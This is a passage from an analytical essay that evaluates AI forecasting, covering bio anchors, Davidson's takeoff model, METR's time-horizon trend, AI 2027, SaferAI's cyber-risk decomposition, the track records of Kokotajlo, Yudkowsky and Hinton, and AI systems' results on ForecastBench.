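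A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Someone, apparently the post's author, replied that she had little room to choose because only one usable study existed at the time. The reader answered that when Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. This shows that a careful person could have reached quite different dates with the same model, though not that pressure influenced Cotra.

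Yudkowsky had attacked the method in 2021, arguing that averaging several quantities nobody understands won't produce a good estimate, and that the first transformative AI would probably work differently from the systems of 2020. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* pointed out that Cotra had allowed for the second objection. By the time developers can afford one expensive route, someone may well have succeeded by it or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky declined to name a year but admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050, which is closer to current opinion than Cotra's figure. Cotra's critics could find and correct her mistake, but Yudkowsky gave no inputs, so nobody can check whether he was right for the reasons he gave.

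### Davidson's model of takeoff

In Cotra's model, algorithms and chips improved at steady rates. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added the possibility that AI systems will do some of the research themselves. Better AI would then speed up work on algorithms and chips, which would produce still better AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

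Davidson's main quantity is effective computation, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. He estimated that an AI system able to do every economic task would need about 10,000 times as much effective computation as one able to do 20% of those tasks, weighted by value. If effective computation grew 2.5-fold a year, that increase would take ten years. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected it to take about three years because AI systems would speed up the research, and he expected significantly superhuman systems within another year.

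In 2025 John Crox published a report card on the model that updated two of its inputs. One was the growth of effective computation, which he raised from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's data. This change alone moved the model's forecast date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

For the second change, he estimated that the best systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Those systems had used around 10²⁷ effective FLOP, so on Davidson's curve full automation would need about 2 × 10³² rather than 10³⁶. That change alone gave a forecast of 2032, and the two changes together gave late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in spending and a range of scenarios, Crox settled on about 2030.

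The faster growth rate comes from data, but the 2.5% is mostly a judgement, which Crox acknowledged was hard to support with evidence. His cautious scenario started from 1% and assumed slower growth and a wider gap, which put full automation in the mid-2030s. His aggressive scenario started from 10% and had AI able to do every task by the end of 2026, which is now almost certainly wrong. AI has not yet gone from 20% of tasks to all of them, so Davidson's forecast that this would take three years is untested.

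### METR's trend

Forecasters can also extend a line without explaining it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, most of them in software, and recorded how often AI systems completed each one. They then fitted a curve for each system:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so they called *h* the system's 50% **time horizon**. The horizon for 80% success was about five times shorter.

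The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If this continued, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. Kwa and colleagues also noticed that the horizon had doubled about every four months since 2024, but they had few systems from which to judge.

Both lines in the table start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and had a horizon of one hour. The table compares these lines with METR's later measurements.

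| System | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | 3.6 hours | 9.5 hours | at least 16 hours |

The trend line that assumed a seven-month doubling time was too low by a factor of almost four within a year, and the line that assumed four months was also too low. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) reported a correction that lowered recent time horizon values by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*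 (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimated that the 80% time horizon for cyber tasks doubles every 4.2 months.

By then METR had few tasks left that AI systems could not complete. Its collection contained only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Its first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) describes any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks. To add a longer task, someone has to spend days or weeks doing it to find out how long it takes.

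METR's trend has been tested more directly than any other forecast in this section, because new systems were measured after it was published. It was right about the direction of progress but underestimated the speed. Because the trend was extended without a theory, forecasters couldn't use it to judge whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last. They could at least have used a model like Davidson's to decide what to check, such as whether companies were spending more or had found better algorithms. The trend also covers fairly tidy software tasks, so forecasters need a further argument to draw conclusions about other jobs or any kind of harm.

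### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, which combined a story with models. Kokotajlo had written an informal scenario in 2021 and wanted to base the new one on explicit numbers. In the story, a company called OpenBrain has an AI system that codes better than its best engineers by March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year.

One of the timelines models extended METR's trend until the time horizon was long enough for such a coder. It then added time for the difference between tidy, automatically scored tasks and an engineer's real work, and accounted for AI speeding up the research along the way. A separate takeoff model covered what happened after the coder arrived.

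*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism. Among other things, it criticises a version of the trend in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take 10*d*(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. This total never exceeds 10*d*, so the horizon becomes infinite after 10*d* months, however short it is today. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, this happens in less than four years.

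| Horizon at the start | Time to reach a working year (2,000 hours) if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 1 second | 8.5 years | 3.4 years |

On the second curve, starting with an AI system 3,600 times less capable delays the result by only ten months, so the forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve and very little on what AI can do today.

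The AI Futures Project had reasons for assuming that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. A person who can manage a month-long project can usually manage a two-month one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills. An AI system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. The doubling time has also become shorter since 2019. These reasons support some acceleration, but not specifically a 10% cut each time, and a single change of speed in 2024 could equally explain the measurements.

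Eli Lifland, one of the main forecasters on the project, read a draft of the critique. He agreed with some of it, disagreed about method, and promised changes to the write-up. He had also released an updated model in June 2025, but titotal thought most of the objections applied to that too. In the comments on titotal's post, a defender of the forecast pointed out that it allowed for the gap between tidy tasks and real work, but conceded that the allowance might be too small. In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier models with the AI Futures Model, which predicted full automation of coding several years later than they had.

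One of the changes concerned how much AI was already speeding up research. AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools. The group now thinks AI did not provide the assumed speed-up until the end of that year. Good data are still scarce, and one of the group's readers pointed out that individual estimates of the speed-up from Opus 4.6 ran from 30% to 700%. The speed-up assumed has a large effect on the forecast date.

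In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project reported that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. If progress continued at that rate, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Growth in computation and in the number of researchers will probably slow, which would move the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

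AI 2027 expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was still about 81% in November. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the error. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a system could probably not score much above 84%, just below the forecast, without guessing or remembering what the faulty tests accept.

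The story's political events are harder to grade. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that in AI 2027, the US Department of Defense starts contracting directly with the leading AI company in early 2026. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but in February 2026 the Defense Secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk. A generous grader could count the prediction as correct but early, while a strict one could point out that the relationship collapsed.

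The AI Futures Project published measurable predictions and graded them within a year, which is more than most forecasters do. But it graded its own work, and the predictions for 2025 were the least dramatic in its scenario. The pace of progress in 2025 is weak evidence for or against the claim that superintelligence would follow within a year of full automation of coding, because that claim depends on a feedback loop that nobody had measured when the group built its model.

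### Splitting an attack into steps

None of these models estimates how much harm AI will do. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to do this for cyberattacks. It divides an attack into steps, much as Carlsmith divided his argument into premises, but most of its steps are things criminals already do and security companies keep records of.

SaferAI tested part of the method in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Security experts looked at AI systems' results on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, and estimated how likely attackers would be to succeed with a system that capable. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), SaferAI expanded this to nine kinds of attack and estimated AI's effect on the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the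 damage they do. The estimates came from a Delphi study with human experts and from language models simulating experts. As in Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's premises, a computer then drew random values from these estimates to find the range of possible losses.

An invented example shows how the parts combine.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 15 |
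| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of then reaching valuable data | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that the victim then pays | 40% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| **Expected damage each year** | **$40 million** | **$161 million** |

No single factor rises by more than half, but expected damage quadruples. Looking only at the chance that an attacker gets in would miss most of the increase. The table can also be used to see where a defence would help. For example, a policy that reduced the share of victims who pay to 20% would cut the total with AI to $64 million.

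Errors multiply in the same way, so if the experts overestimate each of the six figures by 20%, the total is about three times too high. Competition scores are also an indirect guide to crime, because organisers guarantee that each problem has a solution and no defender is trying to stop the competitor. Defenders will have AI as well. In SaferAI's nine models, AI makes attacks more effective, but nobody seems to have compared the models' estimates with losses in later years. Insurers and police forces record such losses, so the comparison would be possible, but it would require working out which attacks would have failed without AI.

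Engineers have used stepwise models for much longer in nuclear power, where the outcomes are known. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total when a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. By the study's estimate, the chance of that happening so soon was about 2%. A 1978 review had already concluded that the study understated its uncertainty. But the study had also warned that small leaks combined with operators' mistakes were a larger danger than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about most, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved both a small leak and operators' mistakes.

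## Case studies of predictions made without a formal model

The *Reactor Safety Study* gave a numerical estimate of accident risk, so engineers could compare it with later accidents. Many of the best-known predictions about AI, by contrast, came from people who reasoned informally and published no model, and often no probability. Admirers and critics of these people still cite the predictions as evidence of who understands AI.

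A successful prediction is better evidence of understanding if it was made before the event, was specific enough to be proved wrong, differed from what people with rival views expected, and came true for the reason given. Someone whose prediction came true for a different reason may not be right next time. The table applies these tests to four predictions, all made publicly and in advance.

| Prediction | Specific? | Different from what rivals expected? | Correct? | For the stated reason? |
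|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021: a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026 | In parts | In parts | Mostly | In parts |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: at least a 16% chance that AI reaches Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Yes | Yes, his opponent said 8% | It happened, though he had not called it likely | He gave almost no reason |
| Hinton, 2016: AI will soon read scans better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | Yes | Yes | Partly on the technology, no on the jobs | No |
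| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 and by default wipe out humanity | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### A scenario written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 that he could, then did the same for each year up to 2026, assuming that his account of the earlier years was true. He expected real events to diverge from the story quickly.

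In the story, the largest models of 2023 cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and companies earn the money back within about a year. By 2025 developers have lost interest in making models bigger and prefer to let them run for longer before answering. They do this with "bureaucracies", which divide a task among several calls to a model, much as agent software does now. In 2026 AI assistants finally become useful for serious work but have not yet accelerated world economic growth.

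*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picked out 35 statements about the first three years and graded them.

| Statements about | Fully correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

This is impressive for a story, but the grader spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. One of the 35 statements was that "the hype is building" in 2022, which would have been hard to refute. The grader also rated how difficult each prediction was, but in 2025 it was hard to remember how uncertain the predicted events had looked in 2021. Graders can also disagree about the facts. This one considered the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models one of the best, while the journalist Clara Collier counted it as a miss because companies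 did train some.

Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to his statements, so nobody can calculate his Brier score. Of the 26 that the grader marked as clearly right or wrong, 19 were right. He would have scored 0.20 if he had been 80% sure of each, and 0.26 if he had been 99% sure, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. He said he was far from confident, so 0.20 is the fairer figure.

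It is also hard to say how much he differed from his rivals. He challenged critics to produce an equally detailed and more accurate scenario that they had written in 2021, and nobody seems to have done so. But he borrowed some of his numbers, including the falling cost of training, from Cotra's Bio Anchors report and adjusted them.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo to grade his own predictions. He had correctly expected capable agents in 2025, but he had thought developers would get them by training language models to play games, especially Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Developers instead trained models on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. Meta had already built a good Diplomacy player in 2022, but that work did not lead to today's agents. Kokotajlo said he had worked out the obvious next steps for the technology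 of 2021 and had been rather lucky with the exact years.

Kokotajlo's worst predictions were about chip factories and politics. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, and AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, said in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing some exceptions.

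When asked how much this record should raise anyone's confidence in AI 2027, Kokotajlo told Collier "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead than his 2021 story but covers more technological change, including AI systems that take over AI research. His success with chatbots and agents is good evidence that he can foresee the next steps for an existing technology, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence, which the 2021 story did not reach.

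### The Olympiad odds

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were arguing about whether AI would become powerful suddenly or gradually, and looked for a disagreement that events could settle. Yudkowsky offered several, such as whether the world economy will double within four years before the world ends, but bets of that kind may never pay out. They chose whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano 8%.

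Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) stated in advance how much the result should count. If an AI won gold, the odds would double in favour of Yudkowsky's view, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit. If no AI won gold, the odds would move towards Christiano's view by a factor of only 1.1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84, the ratio of their probabilities for that outcome), or about an eighth of a bit.

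In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold standard, and Christiano later conceded. An observer who had been evenly split between the two men should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, if the bet was a fair test of their views. Odds of 20 to 1 would take between four and five such wins. Wins would be rare, however. If Yudkowsky's 16% were exactly right each time, he would gain a bit on 16% of the bets and lose 0.131 of a bit on the rest, an average of

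0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 = 0.05 bits per bet.

At that rate he would need nearly 90 independent bets.

The result may support a theory about how AI will develop by less than a factor of two. Christiano wrote beforehand that neither forecaster had thought carefully about the question, which mainly tested his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result couldn't show whether trends are reliable. Still, he said a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

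He had given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and he also said he would change his mind less if one won gold without solving it. That happened in 2025, when the systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

Christiano's reasoning was less accurate than his probability. On the page of the public betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained that he had mostly worried about a specialised theorem prover having a lucky year with easy problems. He had thought a language model very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. The model that won wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that it used no narrow method built for the task. Yudkowsky had not specified how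 an AI would win gold, and said he would have to think more before going above 16%.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano, a former Olympiad competitor, blamed his low figure partly on overestimating how hard the problems are for machines, a common mistake about one's own subject. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they disagreed most. When someone compares many beliefs with an opponent's and bets only on the largest disagreement, the opponent is more likely than usual to be wrong there. Both men still gave gold a higher probability than the 2.3% given by superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

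### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten.

In many tests, programs now match radiologists at finding particular conditions, and American regulators have cleared hundreds of these programs. But hospitals still want radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, increased its radiology staff by 55% between 2016 and 2025. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

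Besides a correct view of the technology, his advice depended on reading scans being most of a radiologist's job, on doctors not ordering many more scans once reading them became cheaper, and on hospitals, insurers and courts accepting a diagnosis made without a doctor. If reading scans takes half of a radiologist's time and AI halves the time needed for each scan, each radiologist can handle a third more patients (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). If doctors also order a third more scans, hospitals need as many radiologists as before.

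Arguments for an AI catastrophe also depend on both what AI can do and how people will respond, and someone can be right about the first and wrong about the second. Medicine is heavily regulated and mistakes lead to lawsuits, so slow adoption there doesn't mean that institutions always adopt AI slowly. Kokotajlo had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026, but he told Collier that the number was already in the billions.

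### Yudkowsky's record

The Olympiad prediction is one item in Yudkowsky's public record, which goes back to the 1990s. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined that record because many newcomers to AI risk were adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster. His *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) presents six examples of what he considers overconfidence.

He calls two of them fairly clear-cut. One is the nanotechnology prediction, which Yudkowsky made at about age 20. The other is a 2001 estimate by Yudkowsky's institute that its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

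Garfinkel accepts that the other examples are open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power building an AI that rewrites its own code and soon takes over the world. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then rise by 20 orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Garfinkel also thinks that Yudkowsky treated early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive when they had large gaps, relied too heavily on an argument based on a theorem about rational choice, and has not publicly taken account of his mistakes.

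Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had long ago disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and that he had explicitly called the 2001 estimate "only a guess". He still holds several of the disputed views, so counting them as errors assumes that Garfinkel is right about them. Yudkowsky has also admitted some mistakes, including losing money on a bet that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, would improve more slowly than it did.

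Critics mainly objected to how the examples were selected. They argued that anyone who has made bold claims for 25 years will have some embarrassing ones, while a writer who never makes bold claims will have none. Garfinkel had himself called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would look better. He later agreed that he should have explained how he chose them. He had read old documents and used the cases that came to mind first.

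Six failed predictions are weak evidence unless readers know how many predictions Garfinkel could have chosen from. Someone who got 90 out of 100 bold predictions right would still have ten failures. The nanotechnology case is harder to dismiss because Yudkowsky spent years working on it and it has the same form as his current view, that a new technology will by default kill everyone soon.

Garfinkel concludes only that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk more than they defer to other intelligent people who have spent years on the subject. The clear-cut cases are enough to support that. Yudkowsky's defenders are also right that he identified an important problem when hardly anyone else took it seriously. That is a good reason to read his arguments but not to adopt his probabilities, because finding an important question and judging the odds are different skills.

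### Claiming a record without scores

Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, complained that Yudkowsky presented himself as a better forecaster than Metaculus users while making hardly any forecasts that others could score. Kokotajlo defended Yudkowsky, arguing that a person can reasonably believe their AGI forecasts are better than Metaculus's without claiming a track record. He believed this about his own forecasts, but agreed that people who don't know the subject well can reasonably trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky. Jotto999 then changed "claimed" to "implied" in the post.

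Yudkowsky had said that he came out of the debate looking better than Hanson, and there is some support for this. Zack Davis, a commenter, recalled Hanson's prediction that AI able to use CYC, a huge database of common-sense facts entered by hand, would arrive well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. Language models have proved that prediction wrong. Christiano also credited Yudkowsky with expecting general-purpose systems, but thought the idea of nine people in a basement taking over the world looked even less plausible than in 2008, because the leading AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts.

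Davis warned that this kind of scoring is too subjective to count as a forecasting record. The two debaters had not given probabilities for a shared list of events, and a clever person can nearly always explain afterwards why their own view fit events better.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders objected that some critics refused to count his unscored successes but cited his unscored failures. The objection is fair. Yudkowsky has barely any track record, good or bad, in the sense used in forecasting research. His old predictions are still evidence about his judgement, but readers should hold the hits and the misses to the same standard.

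### Eighteen months of forecasts compared

Benjamin Todd made formal forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel from August 2025, and in October 2026 he published a comparison of those forecasts with the outcomes. It includes the numbers that the argument about Yudkowsky lacked.

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
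| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Annual revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone by July 2026 |

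Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low, though he thinks his revenue forecast may prove too high. According to Todd, company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, unlike the superforecasters, the public and the AI experts. He suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

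Researchers' forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054, but OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such results in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

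The comparison is less informative than it looks. Todd counts three of his five forecasts as within his stated ranges, although some of the deadlines haven't passed. If these were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of the five 26% of the time. The questions aren't independent, however, because their outcomes are linked, like those of the tournament's AI questions.

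The groups also didn't answer the same questions. Superforecasters gave figures for fixed dates, while company leaders made remarks in interviews and essays, so readers can choose which remarks to count. A prediction that something will happen in six to 18 months is also correct even if it takes three times as long as the earliest date. On a bigger question, Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had been too optimistic about AGI arriving by now. Leaders see unreleased results and decide when to release products, which helps them forecast the next few months but doesn't make them reliable about longer periods or about risk. They also have a financial interest in sounding optimistic.

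Above all, AI progressed quickly throughout the 18 months. The most optimistic forecasters do best in such a period whether or not they understand why progress is fast, just as the most pessimistic would have done best at forecasting the price of hydrogen. Todd's results therefore can't show whose reasoning would also have let them detect a slowdown.

### Past futurists and the choice of sample

Studies of older predictions cover periods in which optimistic predictions were often wrong. Holden Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb gave 0 for a wrong prediction, 1 for an ambiguous one or a near miss, and 2 for a correct one. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* reports that Asimov averaged 0.82, and the yearly counts from its own grading of Kokotajlo's predictions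 give him an average of 1.34. Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most about three, so the difference in scores does not measure their relative skill.

As the section on track records described, Karnofsky thought the futurists' record was fine, while Dan Luu's review of a wider group found that most had done badly. The two looked at different people and had different ideas of a good result. Someone who has heard that long-range prediction is worthless may be impressed when a writer gets a fair share of hard predictions right, but someone who has to act on the predictions will notice how many were wrong.

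How strictly predictions are graded can matter even more. The inventor Ray Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in one of his books and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to assess the book's predictions for that year, they rated only about 42% as true or weakly true.

The economist Bryan Caplan did well in Luu's review, having won a long run of public bets, mostly by betting against dramatic change. In January 2023 Caplan bet Matthew Barnett that AI wouldn't earn A grades on his economics exams by 2029. Within three months GPT-4 got an A on one of them, and Caplan admitted that he would probably lose. His earlier wins had come on questions where little changed.

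People remember most famous predictions because of how they turned out, which is a further problem with using them as evidence. Suppose nobody can foresee AI, and any detailed scenario has a 1% chance of looking as good as Kokotajlo's by luck. If 1,000 people write scenarios, about ten will look prophetic, and commentators will discuss those ten. If only five people write them, the chance that any will look that good is about 5%. A success like Kokotajlo's is therefore fairly strong evidence of foresight if five people wrote scenarios, but worthless as evidence if 1,000 did. Few people seem to have written anything comparable in 2021, which counts in Kokotajlo's favour. People also remember predictions because they failed, and Hinton's remark would be much less famous if hospitals had stopped hiring radiologists.

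A fair sample would start with a list of people drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. It would include every checkable statement they made and what their rivals expected at the time, and the graders would not know who had written what. *2025 in AI predictions* meets part of this standard by collecting predictions from many people and marking them true or false. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers ten tasks for AI that its writer set in advance, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. A calibrated forecaster would expect five of the ten to happen. Ten tasks are too few to show much, but the writer reported on all of them in August, so no failures were left out.

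Large, fair samples are rare partly because grading takes a lot of work. The grader of Kokotajlo's scenario also tried using o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to do the grading. It identified most of the predictions for 2022 and 2023, but without web access its correctness grades differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 2. By August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* was using newer models for much of its scoring.

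## Forecasts made by AI systems

AI systems now make forecasts as well as grading them. They can answer questions that would take a team of superforecasters weeks, and do it in minutes for a few dollars. Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has published AI systems' estimates of the risk from AI. The systems' track record is short, and most of it comes from questions that resolve quickly.

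### From a question to a probability

A language model will give a probability immediately when asked, but the best AI forecasters do research first. They use a scaffold, a program that runs a general-purpose model through a series of searches and prompts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander tried the scaffold sold by FutureSearch, asking how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040, a goal some philanthropists are funding.

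After five minutes the system gave a forecast of 7%, with 212 sources, and charged him $8. Its explanation was that more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's timetable leaves little room for trials and approval, people may not bother with a daily nasal spray, and nobody counts colds accurately enough to confirm a fall. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The similar forecasts suggest that the systems reason much as a good human forecaster would, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know before 2040.

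Cassi AI built the system that led the ForecastBench leaderboard in July 2026. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news on each, and discards results that are old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and sets the final forecast.

### How ForecastBench keeps score

Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest are "market" questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, many of them about one-off events.

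Forecasters answer different sets of questions, so the benchmark adjusts their scores for difficulty. On market questions it subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works through the superforecasters' result. In July 2024, 39 of them forecast once. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. ForecastBench adds this to the market's average score on all its questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the result to an index:

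100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6.

According to Epoch AI, a score of 100 on this index is perfect and 50 is no better than an uninformed guess. Cassi's difference of −0.0220 gives it a score of 76.6, so one point on the index represents less than 0.005 on the Brier scale. Scores also change as harder or easier questions are added to the pool. The superforecasters' score fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their forecasts were two years old and their results relative to the market had not changed.

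### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In the July results, Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement.

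The statistical test measured how surprising the results would be if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the others, so the data are consistent with equal or moderately unequal accuracy. On the market questions, Dominus's 95% intervals convert to roughly 73 to 80 on the index for the superforecasters and 73 to 81 for Cassi. The institute says the results are more consistent with equal accuracy than with AI being better.

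Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had raised several objections earlier in the year. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the AI systems are answering different questions. Many of those questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data helps more than judgement, and most of those that have resolved had short horizons. New systems also enter every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the superforecasters by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, but these are fair points. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026. A reader of the institute's 2025 update thought the comparison was unfair to AI because it set a single model against the median of a crowd.

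The survey that Good Judgment was discussing is also a small test of human forecasters. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. If the claim of parity is correct, AI reached it about two years before the superforecasters' median date.

Dominus's most important objection is that an entrant can do fairly well by copying the market price supplied with each market question, which dates from ten days before the forecasts are due.

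| Market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own runs of AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price supplied with the question | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

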